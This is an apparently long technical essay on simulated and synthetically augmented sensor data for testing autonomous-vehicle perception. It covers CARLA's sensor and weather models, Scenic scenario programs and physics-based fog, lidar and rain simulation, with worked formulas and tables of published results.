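The same group's fog dataset has the opposite error, because it uses identical annotations for the clear and foggy versions of each scene. In its densest fog, a vehicle at 90 metres keeps less than half a per cent of its clear-air contrast but is still labelled as an object the detector should find. Before using such labels to measure recall, a team has to decide beyond what distance it no longer expects a camera-based detector to find objects.

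### Simulated lidar and radar

For lidar, the simulator traces straight lines from the sensor and records where each first meets a surface. CARLA's default lidar has 32 lasers, turns ten times a second and produces 56,000 points a second. Each laser therefore produces 175 points per turn, or one every two degrees, so neighbouring points on a car 10 metres away are 36 centimetres apart. The default range is also only 10 metres, so the user has to enter the real sensor's specifications.

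Each point carries an intensity, the strength of the returned pulse. CARLA's *RayCastLidar.cpp*, the program code for this sensor, computes it as

I = exp(−a × d)

where d is the distance and a is an attenuation rate with a default of 0.004 per metre. At 100 metres the intensity is 0.67. The formula contains nothing about the surface, so a black car and a reflective road sign at the same distance return equally strong pulses. For a real lidar, they differ enormously.

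To imitate lost pulses, the simulator deletes 45 per cent of the points at random by default. It then deletes some of the remaining points with intensity below 0.8, with a probability that rises to 0.4 as the intensity falls to zero. At 100 metres this second step removes about 6 per cent of the remaining points. The simulator can also shift points along the ray to imitate distance errors, but the default shift is zero, and it never adds errors to the angles. Objects in the scene also don't move during each measurement. A real lidar takes a tenth of a second to complete a turn, and an oncoming car with a closing speed of 30 metres a second gets 3 metres closer in that time.

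The lidar code ignores the weather settings, so turning the fog up to its maximum whitens the camera image but leaves the point cloud unchanged. The user can raise the value of a by hand, but with the default settings at least 60 per cent of the points that survive the random deletion remain, however thick the fog. No false points appear near the sensor either, because the rays pass through the air until they hit something solid. This is one simulator's design choice, since monoDrive documents a lidar whose output weakens with the weather. But a dataset with "fog" in its name may have fog only in its camera images.

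Radar is harder to simulate than lidar. A laser pulse travels in a narrow beam and mostly returns from the first surface it meets, so a simulator can model it well as a straight line. Radar's 4-millimetre waves spread over a much wider beam and bounce off the road, crash barriers and other cars, so one vehicle can produce several echoes, some of which appear to come from places where there is no object. Metal reflects these waves far more strongly than a human body does, and the strength of an echo also depends on the shape and angle of the surface. The sensor's electronics then filter out weak echoes, using methods that manufacturers seldom publish.

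CARLA's *Radar.cpp* leaves out most of this. It casts rays in random directions within a cone, by default 1,500 a second, and reports the distance, angle and speed of the first object each ray hits. It does not calculate echo strength, and it switches off information about the material. It uses one velocity for the whole object, so a pedestrian's swinging legs get the same speed as the trunk, although in real radar the difference helps identify a person. Project Chrono's *radar sensor* also records an intensity for each ray and combines the rays into an approximate return, but the result depends on how accurately the reflective properties of every surface are described.

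This is awkward for a team that wants to know how well a detector works in fog. Fog affects radar less than the other sensors, so radar matters most in the missing cells, but the engine simulates it worst.

### What the weather settings change and leave out

The 2017 version of the CARLA simulator offered 18 combinations of light and weather. The later version for Unreal Engine 4 has continuous settings instead, and its *WeatherParameters.h* file lists 14 of them. They control clouds, rain, puddles, wind, sun position, fog density and height, surface wetness, light scattering and dust storms.

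CARLA sets fog density on a unitless scale from 0 to 100. ASAM's *Class Weather*, part of a standard format for driving scenarios, defines fog by visual range. A team that wants 50 metres of visibility in CARLA therefore has to calibrate the setting, for instance by rendering a dark target at several distances and measuring how fast its contrast falls with distance.

The list has no setting for snow, so a team cannot use it to fill any cell that involves snow. In the example with 1,296 cells, a quarter of the cells have snowfall, a third have a snow-covered surface, and some have both, so half of all cells involve snow.

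There is also no setting for water drops on the lens. MathWorks's simulator has one, as well as a setting for snow. Drops stay in the same place while the scene moves behind them, and they distort patches of the image for several frames until a wiper or the wind removes them. Spray from other vehicles is missing too. On a wet motorway, spray behind a lorry can hide the car in front from a camera and appear as a solid object in lidar data.

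Glare and reflections are partly simulated. The user can put the sun low in front of the car, and the camera model adds bloom and flares, but the user picks their strength instead of having it calculated for a real lens and windscreen. Wet surfaces do become shinier, but many game engines compute reflections only from what is already in the picture, so the headlamps of an oncoming car outside the frame don't leave the streak of light on the road that they would in reality.

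The weather settings do not change how anyone behaves, so a fog scene from an engine usually shows people driving and walking as they would in clear weather. Real drivers slow down in fog, pedestrians hurry through rain with their heads down, and fewer cyclists go out. In the 2017 simulator, a simple controller keeps vehicles to lanes and speed limits, and pedestrians wander along a map that favours pavements and crossings over the road. A team can reduce the number of pedestrians when it turns on the rain, but it has to know by how much.

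The settings a simulator does offer also reflect its developers' judgement. A comment in CARLA's *Weather.cpp* gives the light of a real sun at the horizon as about 400 lux, or 0.4 per cent of the 100,000 lux overhead. The default formula multiplies the sun's overhead brightness by the sine of its elevation, with the sine raised to the power of 0.01. At 5 degrees above the horizon, this leaves 98 per cent of the brightness, compared with 9 per cent for the plain sine. The simulated atmosphere may darken the scene further, but the starting value is far from realistic, presumably because the result looked better.

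The way a game engine renders a scene can affect research results. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) varied fog, sun position and other conditions in CARLA and measured how reliably five detectors recognised a stop sign. Fog and a low sun did the most harm, but the size of the low sun's effect depends on how the engine lights the scene. The researchers checked their findings qualitatively against recordings from a test vehicle, and they consider simulated data alone insufficient for training in high-risk settings.

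### Datasets made with engines

The early datasets came from a commercial game. Richter, Vineet and colleagues (2016), in *Playing for Data*, recorded the instructions that Grand Theft Auto V sent to the graphics card, which let them identify pixels that belonged to the same model and material. An annotator labelled a patch once, and the software applied the label to other frames. This produced about 25,000 labelled images in 49 hours of work, or seven seconds per image, while carefully labelling a real street scene by hand can take more than an hour. But the game was closed software, and as Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out, users had little control over its environment or sensors. They could collect the scenes the game showed but could not generate specific conditions missing from their datasets.

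SYNTHIA, from Ros and colleagues, provides more than 200,000 images of a virtual city the group built, including the same streets in different seasons. Virtual KITTI, released the same year by Gaidon and colleagues, recreates five videos from KITTI, a real dataset recorded around Karlsruhe, in virtual worlds the group built, and renders each video in ten versions. One copies the original, four turn the camera, and five change the conditions to morning, sunset, overcast, fog or rain. Because the traffic is identical in all versions, a drop in a model's score between the copy and the foggy version is due to the fog.

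SHIFT, which Sun, Segu and colleagues published in 2022, comes from CARLA and contains more than 2.5 million frames. Earlier datasets had a handful of fixed conditions, but SHIFT also contains drives during which fog, rain, cloud or daylight changes gradually. Researchers can use it to find the point at which a detector begins to fail, and can divide fog into as many bins as they need. Panwar and colleagues note that it lacks matched recordings of the same scene at several calibrated fog levels.

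More recent datasets are smaller and target particular gaps. Adver-City (2024) has about 24,000 frames, and Abbaspour and colleagues report that it recreates dangerous road layouts from real accident reports and adds strong glare and heavy fog. *SimBEV* (Mehr and Eskandarian, 2025) is a tool that randomises CARLA scenes and records them with several types of sensor. FogDrive (2026) has 133,000 frames, each in clear air and at three fog densities.

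All the listed datasets since SHIFT use the same simulator, which makes them convenient to combine. They also share its towns, vehicles and sensor models, so testing a detector on all of them largely repeats the same test.

### Scenes from rules

FogDrive's front-camera frames contain 300,604 labelled vehicles from a list of 37 vehicle models, so each model appears about 8,000 times on average. Changing the weather, paint or camera angle does not give a detector new shapes. If a team used the 50 pedestrian models of 2017 to put 100 objects in each of the 324 pedestrian cells, each model would appear about 650 times. Buying or drawing more models helps, but it takes time and money.

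Procedural generation uses written rules to construct roads, buildings and objects, so a program can make new ones without an artist. One rule might replace "rural road" with two lanes and a verge, and another might replace "verge" with a ditch in 50% of cases, a fence in 30% and a hedge in 20%. A third might build a house from a ground floor, a random number of upper storeys and a roof. A set of such rules is called a grammar because it produces streets as the rules of a language produce sentences. In *Procedural Modeling of Cities* (2001), Parish and Müller used such rules to grow street networks and then fill the blocks with buildings.

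Wrenninge and Unger (2018) used procedural generation to create *Synscapes*, a set of 25,000 street images for perception. Each image shows a different scene, so no two are consecutive video frames. They rendered the images by tracing simulated light from surface to surface, which takes much longer than a game engine's approximations but gives more accurate shadows and reflections.

Most such systems still assemble ready-made parts, so the same hedge can appear on many different roads. *Infinite Photorealistic Worlds using Procedural Generation* (Raistrick, Lipson and colleagues, 2023) instead generates the shape and texture of every plant, animal and rock by rule. In principle, this solves the problem of having only one deer model in one pose. But its worlds are natural landscapes without traffic, so someone would still have to put the animals on a road and make them move as animals do near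 cars.

The rules themselves also limit variety. Gao, Piccinini and colleagues (2025) write in *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* that rule-based generation of driving scenarios often gives "limited diversity and unrealistic cases". Both faults come from the choices made in writing a rule, such as how often hedges occur and how far apart parked cars stand. Cautious choices produce scenes with little variety, while looser ones produce scenes that would never happen.

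In *Meta-Sim*, Kar, Prakash and colleagues (2019) tried to learn these choices from data, starting from a grammar that an engineer had written.

1. The grammar produces a scene as a tree, with a road that has lanes and lanes that have cars, and gives each object attributes such as position, heading and colour.
2. A neural network keeps the tree and changes the attributes.
3. The engine renders the scenes, and the method compares them with real images, using features from an image-recognition network. It adjusts the first network to make the two sets more alike.
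4. If a small set of labelled real images is available, the method also trains a detector on the rendered scenes, measures its score on the real ones, and adjusts the network to raise that score.

In a test on car detection, detectors trained on scenes with learned attributes outperformed those trained on scenes sampled directly from the grammar. The method could not change the number or types of objects in a scene, but *Meta-Sim2* (Devaranjan, Kar and Fidler, 2020) extended the learning to scene structure.

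This approach is poorly suited to rare cells because steps 3 and 4 need real images of the target conditions, and hardly any exist for a deer in night fog. If the team supplies ordinary recordings instead, the method learns to make scenes that resemble ordinary driving, and the deer may disappear from the road or move to where cars usually stand. It makes more sense to learn the common parts of a scene, such as the spacing of traffic, and to set the rare ones by hand.

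### Domain randomisation

In domain randomisation, engineers vary textures, colours, lights and camera positions far beyond what is realistic, with striped cars and purple roads, for example. They hope the network will learn to rely only on what stays constant, so that a real photograph is just one more variation. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) describes a network trained on simulated images of simple objects on a table, with random textures. The network located the real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres without training on any real images of the scene.

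Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues (2018) tested this on cars in *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*. They rendered 100,000 images, each with a random number of car models and some irrelevant geometric shapes in front of a random photograph. They also randomized the textures, lights and camera angles. The cars were not placed on roads, and the scenes did not resemble traffic. They trained three types of detector on these images and, for comparison, on Virtual KITTI, then tested them on 500 real KITTI images. The table gives average precision in per cent.

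| Detector | Trained on Virtual KITTI | Trained on randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 79.7 | 78.1 |
| R-FCN | 64.6 | 71.5 |
| SSD | 36.1 | 46.3 |

Two detectors performed better when trained on randomised scenes than on Virtual KITTI, while the best detector performed slightly worse. This is a strong result for randomised scenes because Virtual KITTI copies streets from the dataset that supplied the test images. However, the randomised set was several times larger, so the comparison does not separate the effect of randomness from that of quantity. After further training on 6,000 real images, the best detector reached 98.5 per cent if it had first trained on randomised scenes and 96.9 per cent if it had first trained on Virtual KITTI, compared with 96.4 per cent when trained on the real images alone. The test images show German streets by day in good weather, so the experiment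 gives no evidence about fog or night.

*Structured Domain Randomization* (Prakash, Boochoon and colleagues, 2019) later restored some realism by placing cars in lanes and pedestrians on pavements, while keeping the random textures and lights. Detectors trained on these scenes did better on KITTI than detectors trained on fully random scenes, on Virtual KITTI, on another game-based set, or even on real images from a different dataset recorded in America. The reason is probably context. A few grey pixels at the far end of a lane are likely to be a car, and a network cannot learn this from cars placed at random in front of unrelated photographs.

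Context probably matters even more for a pedestrian in night fog, who may be only 11 faint pixels tall. A team generating data for this case would therefore do well to randomise what it is unsure of, such as the fog's colour and density, the brightness of the lamps and the camera's noise, while keeping pedestrians where people walk.

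## Scenario programs that sample training and test scenes

A scenario program specifies which parts of a scene stay fixed, which vary at random, and with what probabilities. Fremont, Yue and colleagues presented Scenic, a widely used language for writing such programs, in *Scenic* (2019). They point out that a script that places a dozen cars at random produces cars that face sideways or overlap. A grammar avoids this, but it can't easily express a condition on the whole scene, such as one on the distance between the camera and a pedestrian.

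Scenic is a probabilistic programming language in which variables can hold random values and the programmer can set conditions that every scene must meet. It generates the geometry of each scene and passes the scene to a simulator such as CARLA for rendering.

### A pedestrian in fog, line by line

The program below uses current Scenic syntax to put a pedestrian beside a parked car in fog at night.

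```
 1  param map = localPath('Town04.xodr')
 2  model scenic.simulators.carla.model
 3  param weather = {'sun_altitude_angle': -30, 'fog_density': 80}
 4  ego = new Car
 5  spot = new OrientedPoint on visible curb
 6  parked = new Car left of spot by Range(0.1, 0.5)
 7  ped = new Pedestrian at parked offset by (Range(-2, 0), Range(3, 6)),
 8            with regionContainedIn None
 9  require (distance to ped) > 30
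10  require abs(relative heading of parked) < 10 deg
```

Line 1 specifies the road file, and line 2 loads the library that describes CARLA's cars, pedestrians and roads. Line 3 puts the sun 30 degrees below the horizon and sets the fog to 80 on CARLA's unitless scale. Scenic passes these values to CARLA without interpreting them.

Line 4 creates the ego, the car that carries the camera. It gives no position, so Scenic uses the library's default and places the car at a random point on any road, facing the direction of traffic. Line 5 picks a random point on the part of the kerb visible from the ego, along with the road's direction there. Line 6 parks a second car to the left of that point, with a gap chosen uniformly between 10 and 50 centimetres.

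Lines 7 and 8 place the pedestrian relative to the parked car, 3 to 6 metres ahead of its centre and up to 2 metres towards the traffic. The parked car partly or completely hides some of these pedestrians from the ego. Line 8 also cancels any library rule that keeps pedestrians on the pavement. Line 9 discards scenes in which the pedestrian is within 30 metres, and line 10 keeps the parked car on the ego's side of the road by requiring both cars to face roughly the same way. A usable version would also need to switch on the headlamps.

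Scenic calls phrases such as `left of spot by` specifiers. They can depend on each other, and Scenic works out the order in which to evaluate them. Leaving a gap of 30 centimetres requires knowing the car's width, which depends on the model, so Scenic picks the model first. In an ordinary programming language, the author would have to write out that calculation for every object.

### How Scenic draws a scene

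Scenic uses rejection sampling. It draws a value for every random quantity, checks the conditions, and starts again if any fails. Besides the `require` lines, it checks by default that objects do not overlap. On a straight two-way street, roughly one sample in four from the program above would pass, because half of the visible kerb is on the wrong side and about half of the remaining points are too close. A rejected sample takes little compute, since the simulator has not rendered anything yet.

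Rejection also changes the distribution. If x is uniform between 0 and 1 and the program requires x > 0.5, the result is uniform between 0.5 and 1. A soft requirement, written `require[0.9]`, applies to only part of the scenes. Suppose a fraction q of drafts meets the condition anyway, and the software decides once per scene whether to enforce it. The share of finished scenes that meet it is then

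0.9 + 0.1 × q

or 95 per cent if q is one half. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in a longer paper also called *Scenic*, suggest using soft requirements to guarantee a minimum share of some condition in a training set.

Rejection sampling can take very long when the conditions are strict, and it never stops if no scene can satisfy them. Scenic therefore begins by pruning positions that could never lead to a valid scene. A car 2 metres wide on a road 7 metres wide must have its centre at least 1 metre from each edge, so Scenic can draw the centre from the middle 5 metres. If a scene needs a crossing car within a certain distance, Scenic can drop every stretch of road with no crossing road that close. In the researchers' tests, pruning reduced the number of candidate scenes by a factor of three or more. Their programs needed at most several hundred candidates per scene, which took a few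 seconds.

### The author's distribution

Suppose the team wrote the ten-line program to fill the cell for pedestrians at 30 to 80 metres in fog at night. Line 9 sets the lower limit, and no line sets an upper one. But `visible` in line 5 restricts the kerb to what the ego can see, and Scenic sets that range to 50 metres unless the author or a library changes it. The pedestrian stands at most 6 metres further on, so no scene has one beyond about 56 metres. Almost half of the intended range, where pedestrians look smallest and faintest, stays empty. Scenic reports no error, and a coverage count would record the cell as full.

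Line 10 has a side effect too. A bend of radius r turns the road by s/r radians over a distance s, and 10 degrees is 0.175 radians. If the parked car is 40 metres ahead, the condition therefore rejects every bend with a radius below about 230 metres. On such bends the headlamps point past the pedestrian, so the program removes a hard case that its author did not mean to exclude. A team can catch both faults by plotting the distances and road curvatures of a few thousand sampled scenes before rendering any.

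Even without such faults, the program's author chooses its numbers, and those choices affect measured recall. For example, a detector might find 90 per cent of pedestrians who stand clear of the parked car and 50 per cent of those partly behind it. If pedestrians are partly hidden when they stand less than 1 metre to the side of the car's centre, then `Range(-2, 0)` partly hides half of them and recall is 70 per cent. `Range(-3, 0)` partly hides a third, and the same detector's recall rises to 77 per cent.

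An author can fit some of a scenario program's distributions to data. Fremont and colleagues, for example, took car colours from real statistics but drew their 13 car models with equal probability. Nobody has measured where people stand beside parked cars in dense fog at night, so the author has to guess that distribution. Guessing matters less for training than for testing, because the team may want far more hard cases in training than occur in reality.

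### What the car-detection study found

Fremont and colleagues tested the language with SqueezeDet, a neural network that detects cars, on images from Grand Theft Auto V. They first trained it on 4,000 images from general programs with one to four cars. On new scenes, it had 85.7 per cent precision and 94.3 per cent recall at sunny noon, and 72.8 per cent precision and 92.8 per cent recall at rainy midnight. Bad conditions mainly caused false or badly placed boxes, and they suspect that the training set had too few rainy nights.

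They then wrote a program for a harder case, in which one car partly hides another. The baseline training set was 5,000 images from an existing dataset of screenshots, taken automatically while the game's own drivers roamed. The second training set replaced 250 of these images (5 per cent) with images from the overlap program. The table gives averages over eight training runs, in per cent.

| Training set | Precision, ordinary scenes | Recall, ordinary scenes | Precision, overlapping cars | Recall, overlapping cars |
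|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 roaming images | 72.9 | 37.1 | 62.8 | 65.7 |
| 4,750 roaming, 250 overlapping | 73.1 | 37.0 | 68.9 | 67.3 |

Precision on overlapping cars rose by 6 points with no loss on ordinary scenes. But the baseline's precision varied by about 6 points either way between runs, and the gain in recall was well within the run-to-run variation. The overlapping test images came from the same program as the added training images. The experiment therefore shows that a network learns what a scenario program emphasises, but gives no evidence about real photographs.

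The group also used Scenic to find out why the detector failed on a particular image, in which it reported one car as three, giving a precision of 33 per cent. They wrote variants of the scene that held most features fixed and generated 150 images from each.

| What varied | Precision (%) |
|---|---|
| car model and colour | 80.3 |
| background | 50.5 |
| small changes of position, angle and colour | 62.8 |
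| background, car model and colour | 61.3 |
| position and background, with the car close and at the same angle | 52.4 |
| position and viewing angle, without limits | 67.5 |

The researchers concluded that the car's model, its closeness and the viewing angle contributed to the failure, and that the background mattered least. The table is less clear about the background. Varying the model and colour alone gave 80 per cent, but also varying the background gave only 61 per cent, so the background did matter once the car changed. Changing one feature at a time can miss such interactions.

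Finally, they replaced 400 of the 4,000 training images with scenes of a single car close to the camera. Precision on the general test set rose from 82.9 to 87.4 per cent, while recall fell from 92.7 to 91.6 per cent. Replacing the same number with cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the image the network had failed on lowered precision to 78.7 per cent, probably because the network overfitted to that image. A team whose detector misses a pedestrian should write a program for that type of situation and not just vary that frame.

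### Moving agents and solid shapes

The 2020 version of Scenic added behaviours, which are small programs that control a car or pedestrian during a simulation. A behaviour can make a car follow its lane and brake when anything comes within 5 metres. Conditions can also apply over time, such as requiring the ego vehicle to enter a junction at some point. Rejecting samples wastes simulation time, because a condition may fail only after the simulator has run for a while.

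Early versions also treated the world as flat and objects as boxes. They counted a car as visible if the corners of its box lay within the camera's field of view, even with a building in between. Researchers who used this to label training images had to remove the wrong ones by hand. Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues (2023), in *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0*, replaced the boxes with exact 3D shapes and traced rays to check what blocks the view. In one example they generated junction scenes in which buildings hide a crossing car until it is less than 75 metres away. The condition takes one line:

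```
require (not ego can see car) until distance to car < 75
```

The check still accounts only for solid objects blocking the view, so in the program for night fog, `can see` would return true for a pedestrian whom the fog hides completely.

### Searching for failures and filling empty cells

VerifAI is a toolkit that runs simulations, checks each one against a stated requirement, and searches for violations. It can take its scenes from a Scenic program. According to *VERIFAI* (2019), some of its samplers ignore earlier results, including random sampling and the Halton sequence, which spreads points evenly over the range of each parameter. Others use those results, such as the cross-entropy sampler, which shifts probability towards values that have led to failures.

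A sampler that only follows failures soon repeats the same one. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, therefore added one that divides each parameter's range into buckets and scores every bucket as

Q = m + √(2 ln t / T)

where m is the share of failures in the bucket so far, T is the number of times the sampler has tried it, and t is the number of simulations so far. The sampler takes the bucket with the highest score. After 100 simulations, a bucket with 10 failures in 40 tries scores 0.25 + 0.48 = 0.73, while one with no failures in two tries scores 2.15 and goes next. In seven traffic scenarios in CARLA, the new sampler found slightly fewer failures than cross-entropy but more varied ones. A failure here meant coming within 5 metres of another vehicle, so these tests concerned driving decisions and not perception.

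The share of failures in such a search doesn't estimate the failure rate in normal operation, because the sampler favors scenes likely to cause failures. The sampler also tracks buckets for each parameter separately, so it can cover every fog density and every hour of the day without ever sampling dense fog at midnight.

A team that wants to close coverage gaps can instead list the empty cells, fix the values that define each one, and leave everything else in the program random. The earlier example had 1,188 valid cells. If a program drew them all with equal probability, 1,188 scenes would still leave about 437 cells empty, and it would take about 9,100 scenes on average to reach every cell. A loop over the list reaches every cell in 1,188 scenes. At the realistic rates assumed earlier, the difference is much larger, because a random draw produces an animal in night fog once in 4 million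 scenes. The simulator must be able to render the cell, and CARLA has no snow. Random sampling remains useful inside each cell because it varies everything the list leaves out.

Researchers have also turned scenario programs into queries on real recordings, and *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes taking simulated scenarios to a real test track.

### The industry's language, and programs by language models

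Carmakers and their suppliers have their own standard, the OpenSCENARIO DSL (domain-specific language) from the standards body ASAM. Scenario writers combine its ready-made actions, such as driving or changing lane, and restrict them with conditions. *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (2026) calls the standard purely descriptive because it leaves the method of generating scenes to the user. Two tools can therefore draw different sets of scenes from the same file, so the distribution depends on the tool as well as on the scenario writer. *OSC2Runner* (2026) argues that a common standard makes scenarios easier to exchange than Scenic does, but calls running them in a simulator a bottleneck and offers an engine that runs them in CARLA.

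Since writing either language takes practice, several groups have had large language models write the programs from plain descriptions. *Text2Scenario* (2025) reports that 87 per cent of scripts ran with the best of three models, against 5 and 20 per cent with the other two. *TrafficAlign* (2026) reports invented content in 13 of 120 files. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) reports 99 per cent accuracy on 50 crash reports, but there the model extracted structured facts such as "cloudy" and "straight road", which is easier than writing a working program.

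A program that runs may still describe the wrong scene. Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *David vs. Goliath*, tested 13 models on 30 descriptions and had 11 researchers rate the simulations from five of them. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 52.8 out of 100, while programs written or corrected by people scored 93.8. A much smaller model produced running simulations most often, in 83 per cent of cases, but its scenes often left out key elements or added others. Bauerfeind and colleagues also note that a file containing only comments passes the syntax check.

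*Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn descriptions into scenario programs piece by piece, giving the model similar examples and the code it has already written. The system was tested on 123 descriptions from crash statistics, UN regulations and a driving benchmark. With the best model, 76 per cent of the programs ran, and people judged the resulting scenes 76 per cent correct on average against the descriptions, for a combined score of 58 per cent. Scores were 96 per cent for weather and time of day but only 58 per cent for objects and their movements. The method from *David vs. Goliath* produced working programs for only 16 per cent of these descriptions, although its own paper had reported 70 per cent with GPT-4o on a different set, so success rates are hard to interpret without knowing the descriptions used.

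The system also fills gaps in a description with default values. If it can't identify the weather with a confidence of at least 0.6, it sets the scene to clear weather at noon. If the only detail in a crash report is that the driver could not see the road ahead, the system could produce a sunny scene, and the program would run without an error.

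## Adding fog, rain, snow and objects to real recordings

A scenario program can put a pedestrian anywhere, but a 3D artist still has to model the street and the pedestrian's clothes. Engineers can avoid this by taking a real recording from a clear day and computing only the effects they want to add, such as fog. The camera, street and people are then real, and the annotations of the clear image also fit the foggy one. However, the traffic is still that of a clear day, including the number of cyclists and pedestrians.

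### Fog in a camera image

Over each short stretch dx of the path to the camera, fog removes a fixed fraction β dx of an object's light, where the attenuation coefficient β is larger in thicker fog. After a distance d, the share that remains, called the transmission, is

t = exp(−βd)

The stretch at distance x from the camera also scatters βA dx of daylight towards the lens. Here A, the atmospheric light, is the brightness of fog too deep to see through. Only the share exp(−βx) of this reaches the lens, and adding up all the stretches from the camera to the object gives A(1 − t). If J is a pixel's value in clear air, its value in fog is therefore

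I = J t + A (1 − t)

This is Koschmieder's law. An object and the wall behind it get almost the same second term, so the contrast between them shrinks by the factor t. At the meteorological visibility V, 5 per cent of the contrast is left, so exp(−βV) = 0.05 and

V = ln 20 / β ≈ 3 / β

For a visibility of 50 metres, β is 0.06 per metre. At 25 metres, t is exp(−1.5), so 22 per cent of the object's light arrives. Suppose a dark coat has a value of 0.1 in clear air, the wall behind it 0.4, and the fog 0.8. In the foggy image the coat is 0.64 and the wall 0.71, so the difference between them has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.07. At 50 metres the difference is 0.015.

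Applying the equation requires the distance at every pixel and a value for A. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, obtained both for Cityscapes, a large set of real street images taken with two cameras side by side. Software can compute distance from the offset between the two views, but the result has holes and large errors. The researchers therefore divided each image into about 2,000 patches of roughly uniform colour and fitted a plane to each patch that had enough reliable distances. They gave each remaining patch the plane of a nearby patch of similar colour. They estimated A from the image itself, ideally from a pixel of sky.

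The resulting dataset, Foggy Cityscapes, has five versions, with visibility ranging from 600 down to 50 metres. Adding fog to sunny images worked poorly because their sharp shadows remained. The group therefore kept only overcast images in which the program had estimated the atmospheric light, A, from the sky. This left 550 of the 3,475 carefully annotated images.

Sakaridis and colleagues then took a network trained on clear Cityscapes images and trained it further on 498 foggy ones with a visibility of 300 metres. Its mIoU on Foggy Driving, the set of 101 real foggy images, rose from 34.9 to 37.8 per cent. Training with thicker fog, at 150 metres, raised it only to 36.1. When the researchers kept the learning rate constant instead of gradually reducing it, the score was 34.4, slightly below that of the network trained only on clear images.

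In *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*, Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019) avoided having to estimate distance by adding fog to 25,000 rendered street scenes. Networks trained on these scenes did better on real fog than earlier approaches, and combining the scenes with earlier data helped further.

The equation assumes that fog has the same density everywhere, but real fog drifts in banks. Sakaridis and colleagues also point out that a single value of A is generally valid only by day. At night the light in the fog comes from headlamps and street lamps, so it is bright around each lamp and dark elsewhere. A pipeline that uses a constant A therefore cannot correctly fill the cell that combines fog with night.

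Sensor noise is a less obvious omission. In real fog, the camera adds noise after the fog has weakened the signal. In an edited recording, the noise is already in J, so the equation multiplies both the noise and the pedestrian's signal by t. At 25 metres in dense fog, both shrink to 22 per cent, and the pedestrian stands out from the noise as clearly as in the original recording. Computed fog is therefore easier for a perception model than real fog of the same visibility, which matters most when a team uses it for testing.

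### Fog in a lidar scan

A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so an object at distance R returns the share

exp(−2αR)

of its clear-air echo, where α is the attenuation coefficient for the laser's light. If α is also 0.06, the share at 25 metres is exp(−3), or 5 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the camera. At 50 metres it is a quarter of 1 per cent.

The droplets also send light back. Beyond the first metre or so, their echo from distance r is proportional to exp(−2αr)/r², so it weakens with distance. Closer than that, the receiver detects almost no echo, because it sits beside the laser and the beam has not yet entered its field of view. The fog's echo therefore peaks a few metres from the sensor. A lidar normally reports the strongest echo, so it reports a false point in the fog whenever that peak is stronger than the object's weakened echo.

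*Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021) presents a program that simulates fog by processing each point of a clear-weather LiDAR scan.

1. It multiplies the point's recorded intensity by exp(−2αR).
2. It computes the strongest echo that the fog in front of the object would send back.
3. If the object's echo is stronger, the point stays in place with its lower intensity.
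4. If the fog's echo is stronger, the program moves the point along its beam to the distance of the peak. It multiplies that distance by a random factor between 0.5 and 2, since otherwise the false points would form a perfect circle around the car.

This reproduces a pattern in real scans, which have many false points where the land is open but hardly any where a hill stands beside the road, because the hill's echo is the stronger one.

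The program has no measure of how reflective each surface is, so it uses the same value for all of them. The recorded intensity is then a factor in both echoes and cancels when the program compares them, so whether a point survives depends only on its distance. A black coat and a road sign at 35 metres either both survive or both vanish, although in real fog the lidar would detect the sign for longer. The program also creates false points only by moving existing ones. A pulse that went into the open sky left no point in the clear scan, so it cannot produce a false point in the foggy one, although in real fog such pulses are especially likely to do so.

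Hahner and colleagues tested the method on the Seeing Through Fog dataset. They trained five lidar detectors on 3,469 clear scenes, with and without simulated fog, and tested them on 786 scenes recorded in real dense fog. The table gives average precision for cars, in per cent, at the middle of three difficulty levels.

| Detector | Dense fog, trained on clear scans | Dense fog, trained with computed fog | Clear weather, trained on clear scans |
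|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 46.0 | 47.4 | 77.1 |
| PointRCNN | 45.0 | 48.0 | 76.5 |
| SECOND | 43.0 | 44.0 | 75.2 |
| Part-A² | 38.2 | 42.8 | 73.8 |
| PointPillars | 35.2 | 39.1 | 74.6 |

All five detectors improved overall, which is good evidence that the computed fog resembles real fog in some useful way. But the gains of 1 to 5 points closed at most an eighth of the gap to clear weather. Part of that gap comes from the foggy and clear test sets containing different scenes. Two of the five detectors became slightly worse at detecting pedestrians.

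The visibility-based method derives everything from visibility, but fogs with the same visibility can have droplets of different sizes, which send back different amounts of laser light. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) describes a simulation that starts from the droplet sizes instead. In strong advection fog, which forms when moist air moves over a cold surface, the simulation produced more points from the fog and lowered car detection by about 10 per cent. In moderate fog, its results were close to those of the visibility-based method. Measurements in fog chambers can help calibrate such models.

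### Rain and snow

Rain is harder to add than fog because nearby drops are individually visible. A drop that falls at 7 metres a second moves 7 centimetres during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, so the camera records a streak. Distant drops are too small to see individually and act like a thin fog. *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020) describes a pipeline that simulates falling drops, computes how each one bends and scatters light, and draws them into real driving images. It also describes a learned method that transfers the look of rainy photographs, and a third method that combines the two.

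With this synthetic rain, existing algorithms performed about 15 per cent worse at object detection and 60 per cent worse at pixel-wise labelling, and the error of distance estimates grew sixfold. The rainy and dry images show the same streets, so the added rain alone caused the drop, though real rain might not have the same effect. An earlier paper on the method, *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019), argues that learned image translation cannot be used to estimate a system's performance, because the rain it generates need not obey physics.

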